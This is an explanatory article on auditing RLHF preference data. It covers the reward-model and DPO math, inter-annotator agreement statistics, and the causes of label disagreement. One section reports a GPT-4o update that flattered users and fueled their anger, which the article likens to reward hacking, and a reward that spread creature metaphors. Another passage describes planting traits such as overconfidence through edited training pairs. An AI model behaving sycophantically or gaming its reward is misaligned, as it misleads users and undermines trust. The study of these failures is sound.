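# Auditing a preference dataset before training when no ground truth exists

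## Preference data and what an audit without correct answers can test

Each entry in a preference dataset is a preference pair, which contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. The response marked as better is called the chosen response, and the other the rejected response. AI developers train on these pairs to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The labels come from paid annotators, chatbot users or, increasingly, other models.

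An auditor examines the pairs and labels before training and tries to work out what a model will learn from them. In most of machine learning, the auditor would compare a sample of the labels with the correct answers. Preference data usually has no correct answers, so the auditor has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether two annotators agree or whether the chosen responses are suspiciously long.

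### One pair through the pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. One is in rhyming couplets and the other rhymes only every second line. Suppose an annotator sees them side by side and picks the couplets. The form may have offered a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training commonly keeps only the direction of the preference, so the model receives the prompt, the two poems and a single bit recording which poem was preferred.

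From many such pairs a developer trains a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two responses' scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses, and $r$ for the score. The probability of the recorded choice is then

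$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss that training drives down is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two poems start with equal scores, the recorded choice has a probability of one half and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. A 2-point lead for the couplets raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. If the other poem leads by 2 points, the loss is 2.13 and its slope is about seven times as steep as when the couplets lead by 2. A mislabeled pair therefore has the most effect on a reward model that is otherwise accurate.

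The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Being chosen therefore means only that a response is better than the one it was paired with. As Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong, or both may be fine.

Next the developer trains the policy, the language model that is supposed to produce preferred responses. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pushed too far, this can end in repetition or nonsense, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

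$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, from which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, develop their own method of auditing data:

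$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If the couplets score 2 points higher than the other poem, their odds against it grow by a factor of about 7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It turns the closed form around and writes the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term drops out when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

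$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2. If a pair's loss ends up above ln 2, training has moved the model away from that pair's label.

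Best-of-N sampling is another way to use a reward model, and it takes little compute because it doesn't require training a policy. The developer draws N responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. An auditor can use this to see quickly what the reward model selects for.

### Why the right answer is usually missing

Some pairs have a right answer. If the prompt is a sum, one response may give the correct total and the other a wrong one. If the prompt requires every sentence to start with the letter g, a few lines of code can check. The goldfish poems have no such test, and neither do pairs that depend on values, such as how blunt to be with someone who has just had bad news. For those pairs, the label is the only record of what the right answer was supposed to be, so an auditor who doubts it has little to compare it with except more labels.

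Most public datasets carry only one label per pair. In many open datasets, each annotator rates a different set of responses, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes. In one dataset used in that paper, most comparisons had a single labeler, so only the small remainder could be used to measure disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, wanted to compare different groups of annotators on the same pairs and found that two of four well-known datasets did not allow it. PRISM, a set of people's conversations with chatbots, has one participant per conversation. HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators per pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), but the release that Jha examined holds only aggregated scores and does not identify the annotators. MultiPref is a rare exception, with four annotators on each of its 10,461 comparisons.

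### Reward hacking, misgeneralization and plain inaccuracy

Reward hacking happens when the policy scores higher on the learned reward while getting worse at what the reward was meant to measure. OpenAI ran into something like this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a new reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. Before release, offline evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after release. Its diagnosis is tentative because several changes went in at once, and the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal. Even so, the case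 resembles reward hacking because measures of user approval looked good while the model's behavior got worse.

Misgeneralization is a different failure, in which the model learns a rule that fits the training labels but departs from the intended one on new inputs. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a surge in creature metaphors to the reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The misgeneralization was the spread of these metaphors beyond the Nerdy instructions, the only condition where the reward applied. As they increased under those instructions, they increased at nearly the same relative rate without them. The two failures overlap here, because a playfulness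 reward that favors goblins is already open to hacking, and creature-filled answers had also entered later training data.

Low accuracy on held-out pairs is a separate problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as how often it agrees with a ground-truth reward about which of two outputs ranks higher. Where no ground truth exists, developers use the recorded labels instead, so if those labels favor flattery, a reward model that favors flattery will still have high accuracy. Lambert makes a related distinction between overfitting, where a model does badly on new examples of the same task, and over-optimization, where a policy does improve on the proxy but the proxy was not quite the right target.

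Experiments on reward models support this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it; reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. That study used Longformer, an older and fairly small kind of model, on three narrow qualities (relevance, factuality and completeness), so the weak correlation is the safer finding to rely on.

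### Repeatable, valid, and about the right responses

A preference label is reliable if the same comparison would get the same label again, either from the same annotator a week later or from someone else. Labels may often fail this test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which treats preference labels as a measurement problem, examined pairs of similar prompts in PRISM that the same person had rated. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. These differences are large, though some may be legitimate because the prompts were not identical.

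Validity is whether the labels measure what the developer wanted, and labels can lack it even when they seem reliable. In MultiPref, two domain experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair. Jha took the 2,885 pairs on which the members of each group agreed with each other, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. If the developer had one winner in mind for each of these disputed pairs, both members of one group chose the wrong response.

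Suppose a developer wants annotators to pick the more accurate of two responses and collects 100 pairs. In 70 of them, the longer response is also the more accurate one. One team of annotators is in a hurry and always picks the longer response. Another team judges accuracy, but each member picks the less accurate response on a random 30% of pairs.

| | Team that picks the longer response | Team that slips at random |
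|---|---|---|
| Labels that differ from the intended one | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement rate between two annotators | 100% | 58% |
| Rule that fits the labels best | longer is better | more accurate is better |
| Accuracy of that rule on held-out labels | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy of that rule on the intended answers | 70% | 100% |

The 58% is the chance that both annotators are right (0.7 × 0.7) plus the chance that both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3). Without the intended answers, an auditor can compute only the agreement rate and the accuracy on held-out labels, and the worse dataset looks better on both. Adding more annotators from the hasty team would not help, but directly examining the effect of length would, if the auditor thought to do it.

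Coverage is whether the pairs resemble the responses that the trained policy will produce. If no response in the example is longer than 500 words, the labels hold no information about 3,000-word answers. But a policy rewarded for length may soon write such answers, and the reward model will score them by extrapolation. This is one reason Lambert recommends "on-policy" data, meaning pairs of responses from the model being trained or a closely related one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* similarly warns that accuracy measured on benchmark pairs may mislead when the policy's own outputs look different.

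DPO can also raise the probability of responses that no annotator saw. Its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, so the probabilities of both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then shifts to other responses. An auditor cannot inspect these before training because they have not been generated yet. Samples from the starting model are the nearest substitute.

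### What counts as evidence for a diagnostic

A diagnostic is worth running if its value before training predicts the model's behavior after training. This standard, called predictive validity, is demanding. Measuring an agreement rate, for example, can mean paying for a second round of annotation, which is not worth the money if the rate does not predict the model's behavior, however sensible the measure sounds.

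The weakest evidence is correlation across datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares four public datasets by size, tolerance of label noise and similarity between the paired responses. It reports that reward models trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat those trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. So size alone is a poor guide. But the datasets also differ in subject, in the models that wrote the responses and in who labeled them, and four datasets are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The paper also measures only the accuracy of reward models, not the performance of policies trained with them.

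Retraining on edited data is better because the experimenter changes one thing and observes the effect. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence. They rewrote responses for 5% of the prompts in an earlier fine-tuning stage, then made new pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with the trait only in the chosen response. The trained model picked up the traits. Both experiments establish cause, but only for edits that someone designed. Real annotators may not err at random, and a planted trait is probably tidier than a naturally occurring bias.

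The best test is a prediction made from unedited data that a training run can prove wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched HH-RLHF for pairs whose labels conflict with those of similar pairs, and an arbitration step confirmed 3,873 of them. If these were real contradictions, a model trained with DPO should fail to fit them even while it fits the rest. In training, their loss rose well above ln 2 while the fit to the clean pairs kept improving. The prediction covers only the flagged pairs, so the result doesn't show how the trained policy will answer questions.

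Bhalla and colleagues came closer to predicting behavior. In Dolci, an open preference dataset, they measured which features of a model's internal activity were stronger in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and used the differences to forecast the effects of training. They then trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after. Forecasts for features across the whole dataset matched the observed changes with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit), while forecasts for particular kinds of prompt had an R² of 0.58. The prompts for this comparison also came from Dolci, so the high figure is better evidence of what the model learned from the data than of what it will do on inputs unlike those in the dataset.

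## Agreement between annotators

The most direct way to check a label is to have a second person label the same pair without seeing the first label. Few projects can pay for this across a whole dataset, but a sample is enough. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI gave most comparisons to only one labeler each, but drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool.

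The agreement rate is the share of doubly labeled pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. For $N$ such pairs, let $\text{agr}_i$ be 1 if the two labels on pair $i$ match and 0 if they don't:

$$A_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{agr}_i .$$

Annotators who guess will still agree some of the time, and more often when they have fewer options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an early project in which researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four responses. In the summarization project, researchers choosing between two agreed 73% of the time. Guessing would produce 25% agreement in the first case and 50% in the second. Measured as a share of the possible improvement over guessing, agreement was nearly the same in both projects, at 47% with four options and 46% with two.

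### Cohen's kappa and skewed labels

Cohen's kappa applies this correction to two annotators:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}.$$

$p_{1k}$ is the share of items to which the first annotator gives label $k$, and $p_{2k}$ is the same share for the second. $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator used the labels at these same rates but ignored the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

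Kappa's correction for chance agreement has a large effect when one label is common. Suppose two annotators check 200 responses for policy violations and agree on 170 of them, or 85%. If each marks half of the responses as violations, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. If each marks only 10%, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. In the second case, each annotator flags 20 responses but they both flag only 5 of them, so 165 of their 170 agreements are on responses that neither flagged.

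In one quality check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of items. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a low kappa when annotators agree on most items. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, consider 90% agreement substantial even when one category is so common that kappa falls below zero. They recommend reporting $2A_o - 1$ alongside kappa, where $A_o$ is the observed agreement. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think the low value is justified because reliable annotators must be able to tell the rare category from the common one.

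For preference pairs, the dispute mostly goes away if the annotation form shows the two responses in random order. The labels are then "first" and "second", and the better response is equally likely to be in either place. Unless annotators favor a position, each label comes up half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - 0.5}{0.5} = 2A_o - 1 .$$

A mild lean toward one position barely raises the agreement expected by chance. In the dataset released with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. With ties excluded, two annotators with that lean would agree by chance 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% for two annotators with no lean.

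The auditor has to code the labels by display order. Many files store the chosen response first, so coding by file position gives every pair the same label and leaves kappa undefined. Coding by which model won skews the labels if one model is much stronger. If the original order is lost, the auditor can randomly assign "first" and "second" once for each pair before comparing the annotators.

### Grades, larger panels and missing labels

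Many forms ask how much better a response is. Weighted kappa takes this into account by giving each combination of labels a distance $d(k,l)$, which is zero when the labels match:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d(a_i, b_i), \qquad D_e = \sum_{k,l} p_{1k}\,p_{2l}\,d(k,l).$$

Two annotators give item $i$ the labels $a_i$ and $b_i$. For preference data, the disagreement between labels $k$ and $l$ is usually measured as the squared difference, $d(k,l) = (k-l)^2$, so a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" counts far more than one between neighboring grades.

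Agreement measured by squared differences between ratings can be a poor match for training. On a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, two annotators who answer −1 and 1 prefer different responses, while two who answer 1 and 3 prefer the same one. The squared difference is 4 in both cases. A reward model trained only on the direction of preference gets contradictory labels in the first case and identical labels in the second. An auditor should therefore also compute agreement on the direction alone.

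Fleiss' kappa extends the correction to more than two annotators. If $c$ people label each item and $n_{ik}$ of them give item $i$ the label $k$, the observed agreement is the share of matching pairs of labels within an item, averaged over items:

$$A_o = \frac{1}{N c(c-1)}\sum_i \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1), \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_k^2 .$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of label $k$ among all annotators' labels combined. The final step is the same as in Cohen's formula. Because the annotators' labels go into one pool, different people can label different items.

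Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but it allows distances and gaps. If item $i$ has $m_i \geq 2$ labels and there are $n$ such labels in total,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \quad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i-1}\sum_{a \neq b} d(y_{ia}, y_{ib}), \quad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{u \neq v} d(y_u, y_v).$$

$D_o$ compares labels within an item, and $D_e$ compares all labels in the dataset, whatever item they belong to.

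| | Annotators | Missing labels | Graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | two | uses only items that both labeled | no |
| Weighted kappa | two | uses only items that both labeled | yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | any fixed number per item | no | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | any number | yes | yes, with a suitable distance |

The choice of coefficient can change the measured agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 and Krippendorff's alpha with an ordinal distance was 0.59, probably because many disagreements were between neighboring labels. The choice matters much less when raters simply pick one of two responses shown in random order, because all of these coefficients are then close to $2A_o - 1$, where $A_o$ is the observed agreement.

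The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs and may answer "tie". They choose the same response on 50 pairs, both answer "tie" on 10 and choose opposite responses on 20. On the remaining 20, only one answers "tie". Strict agreement is 60%. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives half a point when only one annotator reports a tie, which would give 70%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* leaves out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which would give 71%. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. Alpha was 0.47 with ties included, while Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68 on the pairs where both annotators picked a side.

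### From agreement to an error rate

An agreement rate is not an accuracy, but under strong assumptions it implies one. Suppose every pair has a correct label and each of two annotators gets it wrong with probability ε, independently of the other and of the pair. With only two labels available, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A_o = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 .$$

Rearranging gives $2A_o - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2$, and so

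$$\varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A_o - 1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 73% implies an error rate of about 16%, and 63% implies about 25%. Annotators who were wrong about 84% or 75% of the time would agree equally often, so the auditor has to assume that annotators are right more often than not.

Two annotators may have different error rates, $a$ and $b$. If they err independently, their agreement rate $p$ satisfies $2p - 1 = (1-2a)(1-2b)$. At 63% agreement, both could be wrong about 25% of the time, or one could be perfect and the other wrong 37% of the time. The difference matters when researchers check crowd workers' labels, because only the crowd workers' labels go into training.

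Pairs also differ in difficulty. If annotators always get 46% of the pairs right and guess on the other 54%, they still agree 73% of the time, but 27% of their labels are wrong instead of 16%. As long as annotators err independently and are never wrong more than half the time on any pair, the true error rate lies between the value from the formula (here 16%) and the disagreement rate (here 27%).

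The summarization project provides a rough test of whether labelers disagree because of independent errors or because they guess on some pairs. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and with researchers 72% of the time on the comparisons with enough shared labels. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, this would imply a 17% error rate, and a majority vote of three labelers should agree with researchers about 78% of the time. If all the disagreement came from pairs where people guess, voting would not help at all. The majority vote actually agreed with researchers 77% of the time, so independent errors explain this dataset fairly well, although a mixture of easy and hard pairs could produce a similar gain.

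The derivation fails when annotators share a bias, because shared bias raises agreement while adding errors. For the hurried team that always picked the longer response, the formula would give an error rate of zero instead of the true 30%. An auditor who knows only the agreement rate cannot put an upper limit on the error rate without assuming that the annotators have no such bias.

### Published figures

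*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind the HH-RLHF dataset, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports agreement among labelers instead. The people who labeled training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. A separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed more often, 77.3% of the time, so selecting labelers carefully does not guarantee higher agreement.

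Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite both figures as evidence of incorrect and ambiguous labels. That is plausible, but the 63% figure may partly reflect crowd workers misjudging what Anthropic's staff wanted. One person's choices also vary over time. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, the same people chose the same side 68.0% of the time.

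Graded labels give lower figures. *Diverging Preferences* reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is based on the difference between each annotator's helpfulness scores for the two responses, before disputed items were removed.

Very high agreement values usually mean that someone has removed disagreements. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators compared the responses directly, the weighted kappa was initially 0.489. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.843 by keeping the three most similar annotations for each task and dropping tasks where even those three were more than two grades apart. Dropping tasks with an average preference of about zero raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 after similar filtering of a successor dataset with more than 40,000 samples, and describes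 this as strong reliability.

Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree may well improve the training data, but agreement measured after this filtering is weak evidence that the annotators are reliable. If three people label pairs by coin toss, they will be unanimous on about a quarter of them. A dataset of only those pairs would show perfect agreement even though its labels are random.

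Review and discussion raise agreement between annotators. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed each annotation, and the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Artstein and Poesio warn that labels produced by consultation cannot be used to measure reproducibility. To measure it, an auditor needs the original, independent annotations.

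*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the best-documented unfiltered figures among datasets from 2026. At least three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which is exactly twice the agreement rate minus one. That is slightly below the 0.46 of the OpenAI researchers in 2020. The tasks are very different, since a long report is much harder to judge than a summary of a Reddit post, but there is no obvious sign that annotators now agree more.

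On any pair of responses, a model that predicts the majority choice matches a random annotator at least as often as a second annotator would. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, two random annotators agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while the model matches a random annotator 70% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the same in simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Lv and colleagues therefore make a common mistake when they call 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. Their test labels are majority votes, which raises the ceiling further. If annotators erred independently 17% of the time, a perfect model would match about 92% of these labels. Their best model reached 65.68%, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

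### Why 0.8 is not a safe threshold

The rule that a coefficient above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 is tolerable comes from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis, in which researchers code texts by hand and look for correlations. Artstein and Poesio recount that Krippendorff offered the lower limit cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more generous scale, on which 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate". The research-report dataset's coefficient of 0.428 falls in that moderate range but is too low to be usable by Krippendorff's rule.

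For two-way preferences in random order, a coefficient of 0.8 requires 90% agreement. The unfiltered preference datasets above all fall well short of that, yet developers have trained useful models on such data. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed how this can happen. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to produce kappas from 0 to 1, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

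In the simulation, when the annotators' errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappas. When the annotators overused one label instead, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could be misleadingly high. This could happen even at a kappa above 0.8 if the correct labels depended only weakly on the input. The simulation used five labels and a single input feature, so its exact thresholds don't carry over to preference data, but the difference between random and patterned errors should.

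Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise looking for patterns in the disagreements. They test whether two annotators' labels are related on the items they dispute. This test cannot work with only two labels, because the annotators' labels on a disputed pair are always opposite. A usable substitute is to count how often one annotator chose the longer response in the disputed pairs. If both annotators err at random and equally often, the count should be near half the number of disputed pairs. If it is clearly higher or lower, the annotators weigh length, or something correlated with it, differently. This method will not detect a bias that both annotators share.

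OpenAI's summarization team tried leaving out workers with poor agreement rates, and the reward model did not become more accurate. This is a reason not to discard annotators for low agreement alone, although the evidence comes from one project with closely supervised labelers, and the team measured the reward model's accuracy rather than a policy's behavior.

### Sample size and task type

The 95% margin of error on an agreement rate $A_o$, measured on $N$ independent pairs, is about $1.96\sqrt{A_o(1-A_o)/N}$. At 73% agreement, 400 doubly labeled pairs give a margin of ±4.4 points, so the implied error rate could be anywhere from 13% to 19%, even if every assumption in the derivation holds. The margin on kappa is twice as wide, about ±0.09. Estimating the agreement rate to within 2 points takes about 1,900 pairs. If many pairs share a prompt, they are not independent, and the auditor should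 resample whole prompts to estimate the margin.

A single overall rate can also hide large differences between tasks, as Artstein points out in a chapter on agreement studies. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. At those rates, a dataset with four helpfulness pairs for every harmlessness pair would show 73% agreement, and one with the opposite mix would show 83%, though the annotators could be equally careful in both. Among the research reports that Lv and colleagues collected, kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

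Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69.00% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer. When a single question covered both, agreement fell to 61.65%. Some of the apparent noise in a dataset with one overall preference may come from annotators weighing the same qualities differently.

Measuring agreement separately for different groups of pairs requires more data than measuring it overall. In *HREF* (2024), an evaluation of instruction following, human agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. An auditor who split 400 doubly labeled pairs evenly among 11 kinds would have about 36 of each and a margin of about ±14 points, too wide to distinguish most of them. A better plan is to choose three or four groups in advance and collect several hundred doubly labeled pairs for each.

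## When disagreement is error, taste or the absence of a preference

Two annotators may agree on 58% of the pairs in a dataset for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies. The pairs may have correct answers that careless annotators miss 30% of the time. Everyone may choose carefully, but 70% of annotators like concise answers, 30% like detailed ones, and every pair offers one of each. Annotators may share the same tastes but read the instructions differently, with 70% taking "helpful" to mean accurate, 30% taking it to mean reassuring, and the two meanings favoring opposite responses. Or they may all agree on 16% of the pairs and pick at random on the other 84% because they have no preference.

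| Source of disagreement | Chance that an annotator repeats a choice | What a majority vote returns | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 58% | the correct answer, given enough labels | more labels per pair, or better screening |
| Different tastes | 100% | the larger group's taste | keep all the labels and model the disagreement |
| Different readings of the instructions | 100% | the more common reading | clearer instructions, then new labels |
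| No preference | 58% | a coin toss on most pairs | allow ties, or drop the pairs |

An auditor can separate taste and interpretation from carelessness and missing preferences by asking the same annotators to label the same pairs again. Telling carelessness from missing preferences requires many labels on each pair. Careless annotators would split about 70 to 30 on every pair, while annotators without preferences would split evenly on most pairs and agree completely on the rest. To tell taste from interpretation, the auditor can clarify the instructions and collect new labels, since only disagreement about the instructions should shrink. Real datasets probably contain all four kinds of disagreement.

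### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed study of the sources of disagreement in preference data. It uses the individual annotators' labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels for HelpSteer2 pairs that the public release leaves out because annotators disagreed too much. MultiPref's annotators chose a response or declared a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as a significant preference.

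A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of their labels were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

These shares alone don't rule out carelessness. If we ignore ties, four annotators who each made independent errors on just under 12% of pairs would split on 39% of them. The evidence for taste comes from the researchers' reading of the pairs. They developed ten categories of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers classified 50 more from each. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. One pair can fall into several categories, so the columns below add up to more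 than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
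| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks the model to pretend to be a database server, and the responses interpret the request in different but reasonable ways. One describes the server in the first person, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input.

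The researchers report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements, and they conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The first claim has better support than the second. Reading a pair shows how the responses differ, but not why an annotator chose one of them. A careless click on the 356-word answer produces the same label as a preference for detail. The taxonomy also has no category for annotators' mistakes. Its "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. So the study shows that taste could explain most of the disagreements, but it doesn't show that the same annotators would make the same choices again.

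### Reward models on divided pairs

A reward model could in principle reflect disagreement by giving the two responses similar scores. To test this, the researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on aggregated labels and some on every individual label, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated scores directly, gave the two responses scores that differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was still 1.22 points, about 80% as large, when annotators diverged, and 1.34 when they significantly preferred opposite responses. Training on all the individual labels did not solve the problem of large gaps on divided pairs.

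Whether a decisive score is appropriate depends on why the annotators disagreed. If the dissenters were careless, the majority is probably right and the score should be decisive. If they had different tastes, training on that score will push the policy toward the larger group's taste almost as strongly as if everyone shared it.

*Diverging Preferences* proposes a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response instead of a single number. The difference between the scores of responses A and B then has the distribution

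$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to give similar scores to similar responses. During training, the researchers set it in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 to a slight preference, and a larger one to a significant preference. Training adjusts μ and σ until the predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' labels.

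Suppose two responses, A and B, have the same mean score and ρ is zero. If σ is 0.2 for both, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call a tie. If σ is 1 for both, it predicts that only 28% will call a tie, while 14% will significantly prefer A and another 14% will significantly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model would give A a probability of one half of being preferred in both cases.

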